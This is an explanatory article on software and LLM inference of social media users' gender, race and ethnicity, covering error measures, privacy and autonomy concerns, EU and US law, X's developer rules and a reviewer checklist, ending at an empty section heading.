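# Inferring social media users' gender, race or ethnicity without consent: privacy, autonomy and disclosure

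## What it means to infer gender, race or ethnicity from posts

Demographic inference means using software to assign people a gender, race, ethnicity or similar category based on other data, without asking them. On social media, those data are posts, names, profile texts, pictures and contact lists. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 91 studies of such methods, the earliest from 2006. Most of the methods had to be trained on accounts already labelled with the category to be predicted. A large language model (LLM), a general-purpose AI model that processes text, can attempt the same task given only a written request.

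In an invented example, a user posts as "nightheron", with a drawing of a heron as the profile picture and a profile that reads "Nurse, mostly nights. Growing black beans on a rented plot. Views my own." Of the user's twenty latest posts, ten are about life on the ward, five about the vegetable plot and three about a husband who burns rice. The other two, in Spanish, are about a grandmother's recipes. The user does not state a gender, race or ethnicity anywhere.

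Software would still have many clues. Nursing and a husband both statistically suggest a woman, and the Spanish posts suggest a Hispanic writer. The word "black" in the profile could mislead a crude program. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* when they searched profile texts for statements of race, and they built a score that ranks "Black farmer" above "Black beans farmer". A program that recognized that "black" described the beans would probably return "female, Hispanic". Suppose the owner is in fact a man with Dominican parents who ticks "Black" as his race and "Hispanic" as his ethnicity on a US census form. The software would then have identified his ethnicity but got his gender wrong and missed his race.

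*Polarization by Default* (2026), an audit of bias in the posts that LLMs recommend, set two models this kind of task. It gave them a user's profile text and posts and asked for the user's gender, political leaning and membership of a racial or ethnic minority in the US sense. The models had to answer "unknown" where the evidence was insufficient, and a cautious model might well do so for nightheron. But the instructions also allowed "strongly implied" evidence, and readers will disagree about whether being a nurse and having a husband strongly implies that a user is a woman.

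### Self-reported, perceived and inferred identity

A person's self-reported identity is the category they give, whether or not someone asks. Their perceived identity is the category an onlooker would assign. The inferred label is the category software assigns to the account. Nightheron describes himself as a Black and Hispanic man. Patients on his ward see a Black man, and few guess that he is Hispanic. A stranger who reads only his posts probably pictures a woman, and the software labels the account "female, Hispanic".

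One person can have several perceived identities, depending on who is looking and what they can see. In *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, Jiang and Vosoughi (2020) had paid annotators judge accounts from pictures, text or both. Judgements of gender differed a good deal between pictures and text, and annotators who had both relied much more on the picture. A profile picture of a heron doesn't indicate the user's gender, and the user may have chosen it for that reason.

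Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *A little bird told me your gender*, use "sex" for the category assigned at birth on medical grounds and "gender" for a person's own deeply held sense of their gender, though social, cultural and legal factors also bear on it. Software can't observe that inner sense and can only work from its outward correlates. Race and ethnicity are also social classifications, and countries draw them differently. The US census lets people choose more than one race and asks about Hispanic ethnicity separately. Yet most of the machine learning studies that Golder, Stevens and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users* listed "Hispanic" as a race. Wood-Doughty and colleagues, for instance, assigned each user to just one of four categories: White, Black, Asian or Hispanic/Latinx. None of these fully describes nightheron.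 Similarly, software that offers only "female" and "male" must misgender every non-binary person it labels, meaning that it assigns them a gender other than their own.

A label is right when it matches the user's self-reported identity. Golder and colleagues concluded that self-report is the only measure of race or ethnicity that seems empirically reliable, though it has considerable limitations, including that few users state their race in a form software can find. Many researchers therefore check their software against the judgement of onlookers. That is cheaper, but it measures how users appear to others. If the software and the onlookers both took nightheron for a woman, the software's mistake would count as a success.

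### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a labelling program performs, and their results can differ widely. For example, a program might sort 1,000 accounts into "Black" and "not Black", where 100 of the owners describe themselves as Black.

| | Labelled "Black" | Labelled "not Black" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner reports being Black | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Owner does not | 10 | 890 | 900 |
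| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of labeled accounts whose label is right, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of people in a category whom the software finds, here 30 of 100, or 30%. Nightheron would be one of the 70 people it misses.

The more familiar measure, accuracy, is the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 920 of 1,000, or 92%, but a program that never used the label "Black" would reach 90%. Cesare and colleagues warn against reporting accuracy alone because a group much larger than the others dominates the score.

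In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three LLMs to infer the characteristics of Twitter/X users from individual posts, and compared the answers with what the users had reported in a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about race 79% of the time, but 79% of the users were White, so answering "White" every time would have been just as accurate. The model correctly identified 96% of the White users and 17% of the Black users. The 79% figure alone is therefore a badly misleading measure of how well the model could infer race from a single post, though it would probably do better with twenty.

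A project can usually raise precision by labelling only the clearest cases, but this lowers recall. How much this matters depends on the use. Advertising tolerates a lot of error, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out, because a misdirected advertisement costs the advertiser little. Low recall is a bigger problem in a health study that identifies only a third of the Black patients in its data, because the patients it identifies may differ from those it misses.

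### Who infers, and what they want the label for

Academic researchers want to know who is posting as well as what they say. Golder and colleagues describe health researchers who study attitudes and experiences on Twitter and need to know users' race or ethnicity to compare groups and detect inequities. Labels also let researchers adjust their figures when a platform's users do not resemble the population. Most of this work depends on the totals rather than on any one person's label.

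Platforms and advertisers want to tailor services and target advertisements to users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered social media and video companies to describe their data practices. Its report, *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024), found that most of them collected or inferred demographic information about users, most often age, gender and language. Very few reported doing so for race or ethnicity. This is only limited reassurance, because some of the companies that reported no demographic data still obtained ready-made audience groups from third parties, which could be sorted by age or household income. Where a platform does know users' race, that knowledge can be used to harm them. Wood-Doughty and colleagues cite advertisers who used Facebook's knowledge of its users' racial identities to discriminate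 illegally in job and housing advertisements.

Much less is public about how governments use these inferences. *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, a paper from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists "legal investigation" beside marketing and personalisation as a use for demographic prediction. An investigator would use the label to narrow down who might be behind an account. Researchers can also use inference to check on the state. Golder and colleagues' review includes an audit of a social media monitoring tool used for policing, in which researchers assigned a race or ethnicity to the people whose tweets the tool had picked up.

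Anyone with access to an LLM can now attempt these inferences. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave web-connected models only the usernames of 1,384 survey participants and obtained estimates of gender, age, class and politics. The models inferred gender most reliably. LLMs can also infer ethnicity from names alone. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, reached up to 84.7% accuracy on US voter records without training a model for the purpose. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), even small models detected signs of gender and age that Reddit commenters may never have meant to give.

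Two of the three models that Pagan and colleagues tested refused to make most of the inferences, but the third mostly answered, so a refusal from one chatbot is only a small obstacle. A private person may want the label only out of curiosity. Wood-Doughty and colleagues also consider someone who uses it to track or harass members of a minority, and Alizadeh and colleagues consider its use in political influence campaigns.

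### Privacy, autonomy and transparency

The objections to demographic inference fall under three headings that people often run together.

Privacy depends on what becomes known and to whom. Nightheron's followers know that he is a nurse and has a husband. An inferred label can turn such scattered remarks into a fact about him that somebody can sort, sell or pass on. This may still violate his privacy even though every post was public, because he did not publish the conclusion himself.

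Autonomy concerns who decides how to describe a person. Nightheron's pseudonym, his picture and his silence about gender are part of his self-presentation, his choice of what to show about himself, to whom and in which setting. Software that infers what he left out overrides part of that choice. This can happen even if nobody else sees the result, such as when a platform uses the inferred label only to decide what to show him.

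Transparency concerns whether a person can learn of the label and contest it. Twitter listed a gender for each user in the account settings, but several menus deep and behind a password. When Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues surveyed 109 users in 2020, 61% did not know whether they had ever given Twitter their gender. A label in a researcher's file or a stranger's chat window is even harder for the person to find or contest.

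The FTC's definition of "privacy" covers most of these concerns together, since it includes unknown or unwanted collection, use and inference over which companies have given people little control. That may suit a regulator, but someone running a project will find it more useful to separate privacy, autonomy and transparency, because a measure that addresses one can leave another unresolved. Wood-Doughty and colleagues let others use their data and models only for population-level analysis, never to profile individuals. This protects privacy considerably, but the people counted still had no say in their categories and were not told about them. Conversely, a platform could show every user their label, with a button to correct it, and still use the label to sell advertising. An upfront disclosure is a statement, made before the results are presented or the inferences used, of what someone inferred,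 how, with what errors and with what protection. It bears most directly on transparency, and helps with autonomy only if people can act on it.

More accurate software can make the privacy harm worse. Suppose a better program correctly labels nightheron as a man, Black and Hispanic. His three posts about a husband did not reveal that he is gay while readers took him for a woman, but they do once "man" is attached to the account. He has told his friends that he is gay, but not his employer. Correct labels also help with re-identification, the linking of a pseudonymous account, a quotation or a data record to a named person, because they shorten the list of people he could be. In the experiments in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an LLM summarised a person's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts, including demographics, and a second step searched the web for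 the person's name, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

A correct inference also undermines the user's autonomy. He left his gender and race off his profile, and someone inferred them without his agreement, even if they chose the categories he would have chosen himself. He still has no way of finding out, and he might well want to know even when there is no mistake to correct, because he could object to how the labels are used. Missing a housing advertisement because of a correct label, for example, does him more harm than seeing one because of a wrong label.

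More accurate inference would misgender fewer people and produce fewer false findings about groups. But it would also give an employer or a harasser more reason to trust the labels.

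## Deciding whether to infer at all: purpose, consent and the law

Some projects infer gender or ethnicity without needing to. In *Birds of a feather?*, Cooper, Diaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,319 posts about avian influenza on X (formerly Twitter) and used software to infer the age, gender and ethnicity of the people who posted them. The software labelled 71% of these people male and, of those it assigned an ethnicity, 78% non-Hispanic White. But the study's conclusions are about the anger, fear and misinformation in the posts, and it does not compare demographic groups. Without the labels, the paper would have lost only a few lines of description. A reviewer should therefore first ask which finding or decision depends on the label.

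### What the label is for

Inference matters a lot in some projects, such as those that use the labels to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 71% of the people posting about a vaccine are men, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women oppose it. In a raw count, 54% of the posters are opposed. Weighting men and women equally, to match the general population, lowers the figure to 50%.

Labels can also show that a disease is harming one group more than others. Andrus and Villeneuve's *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for COVID-19 symptoms, but states and localities often left it out. The particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latinx people stayed largely hidden until data collection and inference improved.

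Auditing software for bias also requires labels. An auditor has to know users' race to find out whether a filter for abusive posts wrongly removes more posts by Black users than by White users. Withholding race from the filter does not make it fair, because other features can act as proxies for race. Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, cite a harmful-post detector that flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in White English. In experiments on Twitter data, they identified text features that acted as proxies for gender and weakened those features' link to gender. This made their models fairer and reduced performance only very slightly, even when software had to infer the users' gender. They chose gender because software can infer it very accurately, and they accept that inferred attributes are unsuitable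 for this work when accuracy is low.

Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that collecting more demographic data is always the answer. Collecting it can expose marginalised people to new harm and expand surveillance in the name of fairness, and in their view clever methods and enough data will not overcome discrimination alone. An audit also doesn't need a label for every user. Wang and Singh tested their approach on people who had agreed to let researchers link their survey answers to their Twitter accounts. They consider such surveys prohibitively expensive for analyses of millions of users, but an auditor can use about a thousand acceptable posts per group to estimate how often a filter wrongly removes such posts. Fairness is a good reason to infer when a volunteer sample is out of reach, but not to keep the labels after the audit.

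All of these uses need only group totals. Other projects use a label to decide what happens to a particular person, and a good cause is much less reassuring in those cases. Klein, Meanley and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Using Twitter for PrEP-Related Interventions*, built software to find gay and bisexual men in the United States from their tweets and profiles. This was groundwork for sending them messages or advertisements about pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that prevents HIV infection. The software found 10,043 accounts, and it was right about roughly 85% of the 1,000 that were checked. If that rate holds for the whole list, about 1,500 people are on it by mistake.

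The men on the list had stated their own orientation, but not to a health programme. Of the users whose age the software could find, a third were between 13 and 24. Klein and colleagues favour social media partly because younger men can find it hard to talk to their doctors about sex with men. Some of these younger men will also be hiding this from their parents, who might see a message about HIV prevention on a shared screen. Recruiters who narrowed the list further by inferred ethnicity or gender would add more guesses, and more sensitive facts, to each person's record.

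*HIV Risk on Twitter* (2017), which draws on two years of work with clinicians, ethics boards and HIV communities in San Diego, identifies ethical dilemmas in collecting the data, inferring risk by imperfect methods and acting on the results. Using only totals avoids most of the dilemmas in acting on the results. Projects meant to reach individuals could often avoid them too, by advertising to everyone in a city and letting interested people come forward.

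### Asking people, or counting without keeping labels

In *Social Media Data* (2020), Singh, Polyzou and colleagues include proportionality among their ethical principles for work with social media. Researchers should make sure that they could not do the study in a less invasive or more equitable way. The obvious alternative to inferring users' gender, race or ethnicity is to ask them.

A team that wants to know what share of a platform's users are women can survey a random sample. The number of answers it needs is

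n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share and e is the margin of error. Setting p at 0.5, the least favourable value, and e at 0.03 gives 0.9604 / 0.0009, or about 1,067. About 95 of 100 such samples will give a share within 3 percentage points of the true one. The number is practically the same for a platform with a hundred thousand users as for one with 200 million.

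But this assumes that everyone in the sample answers, and most people ignore surveys. Suppose 40% of the users are women, and 12% of the women but only 8% of the men respond. The team would have to send about 11,100 invitations to collect 1,067 answers, and half of those answers would come from women. It would report 50%, plus or minus 3 points, when the true share is 40%. Sending more invitations would only narrow the margin around the wrong number. The team can give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely responded, using what it knows about everyone it invited, such as how often they post. This helps only as far as those facts explain who responds.

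A sample of this size also gives imprecise figures for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of users would supply only about 53 of the 1,067 answers, so any figure for that group alone would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

So a survey isn't automatically more accurate than software. Its main advantage is that people choose their own category, know that someone is recording it and can refuse. Andrus and Villeneuve say self-identification arguably carries the least privacy risk but can also leave the most gaps in the data. Recruiting can also be awkward, because X's *Developer Agreement* page prohibits bulk direct messages and uninvited mentions. A team can't have software write to 11,100 accounts, so it would need paid advertisements or a survey panel whose members volunteer their usernames.

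Another option is to count only users who chose to state their identity publicly in a profile or post. But this would exclude users like nightheron, who state neither gender nor ethnicity. People who write "Black" in their profile may also post about race more than other Black users do, which would distort many comparisons. The PrEP study also shows that stating an identity publicly doesn't settle what others may do with a list of the people who stated it.

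Researchers can also estimate a total without learning any one person's answer. In a randomised response survey, each respondent secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads truthfully answer a question such as whether they are non-binary. Those who get tails toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If π is the true share, the expected share of "yes" answers is π/2 + 1/4, so 30% answering "yes" implies that 10% are non-binary. A "yes" from any one person reveals little, because the coin produces most of the "yes" answers. But correcting for the coin tosses doubles the margin of error, so a margin of 3 points requires about 4,270 answers instead of 1,067.

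If the team has to use software, it can at least discard the labels as soon as it has counted them. The software still labels each account, but nobody can look up nightheron's label afterwards. The team then has to correct the count for the software's mistakes. The invented program in the previous section labelled 4% of accounts "Black" when 10% of the owners were Black. Suppose the team knows from a test sample that the program correctly labels 30% of Black users and wrongly labels 1.1% of everyone else as Black. The corrected share is then (0.040 − 0.011) / (0.30 − 0.011) = 0.10, or 10%. Its accuracy depends on those two rates, which may be different in another population.

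### Whether posting in public is consent

Many researchers neither ask for consent nor look for an alternative, because the posts are public. Cooper and colleagues state that "patient consent or approval from an institutional review board were not required" for this reason. (An institutional review board is the committee that reviews research on people at a US institution.) Barbieri, Delore and colleagues (2026) went further in *Exploring the Lived Experience of Acne in the United States*, a study of posts by 432,234 people. They write that they did not seek approval because "users automatically grant their consent for the reuse of their data" by posting on public platforms.

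Cooper and colleagues claim that consent was unnecessary, which may be true, but Barbieri and colleagues are wrong to claim that users gave it. To consent, a person has to know roughly what they are agreeing to. Someone who asked about acne scars on TikTok in 2024 did not know that a team including employees of the drug company Sanofi would use software to infer their gender from their username and vocabulary. They may not even have decided to post publicly. Singh and colleagues found in 2020 that five of six large platforms made new accounts public by default. The acne study's results section also reports that 57% of users "self-identified as female", although software had inferred many of these labels.

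A better argument for not asking is that asking for consent would often defeat the study. People who spread false claims about bird flu would be the least likely to agree to research on those claims. And no one thinks a historian needs permission to quote letters to a newspaper. These are good reasons to let researchers read and count public posts, but they don't obviously justify inferring facts about the writers that they didn't state in their posts.

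US research rules depend mostly on where the data came from. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available (45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)). The University of Pennsylvania's review board exempted Klein and colleagues' study on this ground, citing the exemption by its older number. Exempt projects don't have to meet the rule's requirements for informed consent and full board review, but they can still cause harm. A list of 10,043 men thought to be gay or bisexual could do a lot of damage if someone misused it.

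The exemption may also not fit inferred labels. Since its 2018 revision, the Common Rule has covered people about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information, as well as those whose information the researcher obtains. A researcher who infers nightheron's ethnicity generates information that nightheron never made public. It is unclear whether the label counts as "private information" under the rule, so a team should ask its board rather than exempt itself. Even a full review may miss some harms, because under the rule boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as risks of the research.

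The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity better explains what can go wrong with public data. On this view, a flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it, even if the information was not secret. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. When nightheron jokes to his followers that his husband burns rice, he is making small talk. If a data company passes the joke to his employer as evidence of his sexual orientation, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms have all changed.

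Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, object that the theory deals only with meaningful items of data, such as a person's age, and leaves out what software can infer from other data. This gap seems narrower than they suggest. Once software has labelled an account "Hispanic", the label is itself a meaningful item, and one can ask whether it should pass to a researcher or an advertiser. Their other objection, that it is hard to condemn a practice that has become normal with a theory based on norms, is harder to answer. Demographic profiling by advertisers may already have become normal. They propose asking instead what harm a use of personal data causes, such as discrimination or manipulation, regardless of whether the data were public, private or inferred. This test can identify harmful customs, but it is less useful when a label does no harm and the person would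 still have refused it. A reviewer would do well to ask both what harm a label could cause and whether it should pass to the recipient.

Software inference differs in scale and permanence from the guesses that everyone makes about a writer's gender and ethnicity when reading a profile. Defenders of inference compare the two, arguing that nobody thinks readers need permission to guess. But a reader sees a few accounts, forms a vague impression and forgets it, while software can label hundreds of thousands of accounts and store the results in a sortable file. Anyone with such a file could find every gay Black nurse in a city in seconds, which nobody could do by reading profiles. X gives developers 24 hours to delete a user's content when the user asks, but a label computed from a deleted post may survive in a spreadsheet. The defenders' comparison is much stronger for projects that discard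 their labels and keep only totals.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats ethnicity and gender differently. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", and data about health, sexual orientation, religion, politics and a few other matters, unless an exception applies. Gender is not on the list, so inferring it requires only an ordinary legal basis under Article 6, such as a legitimate interest that the user's interests do not override.

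Article 9 also covers sensitive facts that someone has to deduce. The EU Court of Justice settled this in 2022 in case C-184/20, about a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, and the Court held that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly get the same protection. Similarly, Nightheron's posts about his husband reveal his orientation once software labels him a man, so even a gender label can bring a project under Article 9. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so it covers wrong inferences too.

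One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case the Court asked whether the user had clearly and deliberately chosen to make the data accessible to everyone. A public profile that reads "Black farmer" might pass that test, but nightheron did not make his ethnicity public by posting recipes in Spanish. Most academic projects will have to rely on the exception for scientific research and statistics, which applies only under an EU or national law that provides safeguards, so what a team may do depends partly on its country. Recital 162 of the GDPR also separates totals from individual decisions. When data serve statistical purposes, nobody may use them to support decisions about a particular person.

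A team that infers gender still has legal duties. Under Article 14, it must tell users what it is doing with their data. If that would take disproportionate effort, it must protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Users can also demand that the team correct inaccurate data. The Court applied this right to gender in 2025 in case C-247/23, after a transgender man asked the Hungarian authorities to correct his gender in their asylum register. Before starting a project that infers ethnicity on a large scale, the team must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

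In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The changes were not yet law in early December 2026. On October 21, the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), that final negotiations had to wait until the European Parliament agreed on its own position. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments tabled in the Parliament. On November 19, a coalition was still appealing to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

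The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not always count as personal just because someone could identify the person. Researchers might then have argued that a file of pseudonymous posts fell outside the GDPR. The member states refused, and in March the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted that a Council draft had already dropped this change, along with a new definition of scientific research. According to White, the Council does want to allow the use of sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. Latvia objected, in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), that an exception for one technology could undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. As the Commission drafted it, this exception is for sensitive data that remain in a system despite efforts to keep them out,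 so it would not help a project that sets out to infer ethnicity.

The rule for advertising is stricter. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses GDPR Article 9 data, even if the user consents. In the EU, a platform may not target an advertisement at people it has inferred to be Hispanic, but it may still target women.

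Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and certain other attributes, not including gender. The Act defines biometric data as data, such as facial images, produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban can therefore cover a program that infers race from profile photographs, but not one that infers it from names or the content of posts.

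Under the Act's separate rule on emotion recognition, the Commission's 2025 guidelines count the way a person types as biometric data, but not the content of a text. The same reasoning should hold for inferring ethnicity, even if writing is a kind of behaviour. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process GDPR Article 9 data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The Commission later proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports the final vote in June on amendments to the Act, so auditors should check the current wording before relying on the 2024 text.

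### US state law and X's own rules

US state privacy laws mostly bind companies, and many exempt universities and non-profits. These laws commonly treat racial or ethnic origin as sensitive and gender as ordinary data, though some, including Oregon's and Maryland's, also protect a person's status as transgender or non-binary. Virginia requires consent before a company processes sensitive data. Maryland allows such processing only where strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested.

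These laws usually exempt publicly available information, but California's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that a guess based on public posts isn't itself public. An inference that a business uses to build a profile of a consumer is personal information, and the consumer may ask to see it even if it came from public sources. Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them. Colorado's rules explicitly require consent for most "sensitive data inferences." A company can make one without consent only about adults and teenagers, and only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours, shares it with nobody and uses it for nothing else.

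A platform's contract can forbid inferences that the law allows. On its *Restricted use cases* page, X forbids developers to "derive or infer" a user's racial or ethnic origin, or to store such an inference. The same restrictions cover health, politics, religion and sexual orientation, but not gender. X's developer contract incorporates these rules, so they bind everyone who collects posts through X's official interface. X also prohibits collecting posts by scraping the site.

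X does permit aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs. It is unclear whether this covers software that infers ethnicity from names, because the software has to guess each user's ethnicity before it can count anything. The natural reading is that a team may compute totals if it never saves an inferred ethnicity beside an account, but a careful team would get X's agreement in writing. A repeat of the avian influenza study would need to be redesigned, because the original collected usernames with the posts and inferred ethnicity from names.

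Inferring gender may also break X's rules, which prohibit "individual profiling", a term that could describe a file of named accounts with a gender beside each. A team may also be barred from training its own classifier on X data. The *Developer Agreement* page lists using X data to train machine learning models among the prohibited activities, while the page on restricted uses mentions only foundation and frontier models. X's separate rules for advertisers, on its *Targeting of Sensitive Categories* page, bar them from targeting people by racial or ethnic origin, or by gender identities other than cisgender.

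### An order of checks for a reviewer

Suppose a US university wants to know whether Hispanic nurses write about burnout on X more often than other nurses do, and nightheron's posts are in its data. A reviewer could check the purpose first, because most of the legal tests depend on whether the inference is necessary, and nobody can judge that without knowing what it is for.

1. Name the result that depends on the label. Here it is the comparison between Hispanic and other nurses, which is impossible without ethnicity. Nothing in the question depends on gender, so the team should not infer it.
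2. Decide whether the project needs totals or individuals. This one needs totals. If the team later wants to offer help to nurses who seem burnt out, that is a new project, and it should start with their consent.
3. Try the alternatives. A nurses' association could survey its members about ethnicity and burnout, and ask for permission to link the answers to their X accounts. If the team can afford this and enough Hispanic nurses respond, the review can stop here.
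4. Read the platform's terms. X bars inferences about health as well as ethnicity, and burnout may well count as health. The team would have to keep totals only and ask X whether its method is acceptable.
5. Find out where the users and the team are. If the project monitors people in the EU, the GDPR can apply even to a US university. The team would then need an Article 9 exception for ethnicity and another for health.
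6. Send the project to the ethics board, with a description of the labels that the software will generate. A board that hears only about "public posts" can't judge the main risk.
7. Ask some Hispanic nurses who use X what they think of the plan. They know the norms of the setting better than the board does, and they may foresee harms that it would miss, such as a hospital using the results against its staff.
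8. Set limits in writing before any software runs: the error rate above which the team will give up, the smallest group it will report on, who can see the labels and when it will delete them. If nightheron's hospital has only two Hispanic nurses on the night shift, a figure for that shift is practically a statement about him.

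## How the inference is made, and who is misclassified

A team needs to know what errors to expect before it can sensibly decide what error rate would make it abandon the inference. The errors depend largely on whether its software uses names, words, profile pictures or the accounts a person follows. In each case, the software relies on patterns among people whose gender or ethnicity is on record, and the team assumes that the same patterns hold for the people being labelled.

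### Names

Most name-based tools start with a reference list, such as the US government's records of baby names, and calculate what share of the people with each name belong to each group. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) give the example of Leslie in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, a new Leslie has a 77% chance of being a woman. Many researchers turn that probability into a label, so they classify every Leslie as a woman and misgender the other 23%. A longer list would not help, because people of different genders share the name. Researchers who need only totals can add up the probabilities instead, counting 100 Leslies as 77 women rather than 100.

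For race, the standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. It multiplies two figures from census data for each race:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

For each racial group, the method multiplies the group's share of people with a given surname by the proportion of that group living in the person's district, then scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. One of them lives in a district that is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The products are 0.00016 for Black and 0.00006 for White, so the person's estimated chance of being Black is 73%. If they move to a district where the two proportions are reversed, the estimate falls to 14% and the label changes to "White".

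Dasanaike cites evidence that BISG most often mislabels people from racial minorities as White when they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods. A study of race and income that relied on BISG would therefore count many richer Black people as White, and could exaggerate the income gap between Black and White people.

Name-based tools also fail when their reference list of names comes from a different population. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. Names can also mislead about race, because Black and White Americans share many names as a result of slavery, and people may take a spouse's surname. In one study reviewed by Golder and colleagues, a surname method correctly identified 94% of White users and 33% of Black users.

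Many social media users also don't use their real names. O'Connor, Golder and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age*, cite an estimate that 52% of users can't be classified by gender from their names. They also warn that matching usernames against a list of names could cause the account PAUL_BAKERY to be mistaken for a person's. The username "Nightheron" isn't on any such list. If he used his real name, his Spanish surname would probably get him labelled "Hispanic" and not "Black", though he is both.

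### Words

A text classifier learns from posts by people whose group is on record. It turns each text into numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and learns a weight for each number. In logistic regression, a common method, the program adds the weighted numbers to a starting value to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the starting value for "woman" is −0.5, and the word "ward" adds 0.4 and "husband" adds 1.5. A text with one of each scores 1.4, which gives an 80% chance that the writer is a woman. A program could misgender nightheron in this way without any single word determining the result.

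Newer programs often replace word counts with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *Hidden Signals in Language* applied logistic regression and decision trees to embeddings of more than a million Reddit comments. The labels came from flair, a short tag that users choose for themselves. The study tested predictions of gender, age, country and personality type, but not race.

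The study measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the groups. It then subtracted the score of a program that always guesses the largest group. The average gain was 0.25 for gender, 0.24 for being under 25 and between 0.20 and 0.23 for personality traits. These gains are modest. In a forum split evenly between men and women, always guessing the same gender scores 0.33, so a gain of 0.25 means a score of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. The study had also searched for promising combinations of forum and trait beforehand, which inflates the averages. Still, the traits could be predicted to some degree, though not always in the forums one would expect. Forums about feminism, for example, did not make gender especially easy to predict.

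Text classification rests on the assumption that people in a group write alike, and differently from everyone else. A classifier may instead learn the topics that a group often discusses, and mislabel other people who discuss them. Not all Black Americans use African American English online, so a classifier that relies on dialect will miss many Black users. Golder and colleagues question the use of such features without validation. They also describe a study whose researchers assumed that users in Los Angeles County were of Mexican descent, built a dictionary of the group's vocabulary on that basis, and used it to train a model. Any error in that assumption would carry over into the model's labels.

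### Profile pictures

Image software looks for a face in the profile picture and compares its features with those of labelled faces. Face++, a commercial product that many Twitter studies used, classifies faces as Asian, Black or White, and has no category for Hispanic people. The method assumes that the picture shows the account's owner and that a face reveals how a person identifies.

The first assumption often fails. Golder and colleagues cite a test in which 30.8% of Twitter users had a single detectable face in their profile, and about 80% of those faces could have been the user's own. The method could therefore have worked for only about a quarter of the accounts. It could not have labelled Nightheron from a drawing of a heron. Accuracy also varies among users who do show their faces. Lockhart and colleagues cite research in which software that classifies gender from faces was least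 accurate for dark-skinned women.

Researchers have sometimes confused the software's confidence with its accuracy. Four studies in Golder and colleagues' review, all using at least part of the same data, reported that Face++'s average confidence in its race labels was roughly 86%. One of them compared the labels with 100 hand-labelled pictures and found 79% agreement. One study in the 2024 review checked more thoroughly, using LinkedIn profiles, electoral rolls and personal websites. It found that Face++ was right about gender for 88% of the users with a usable picture, but for only 45% of all users.

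### The accounts a person follows

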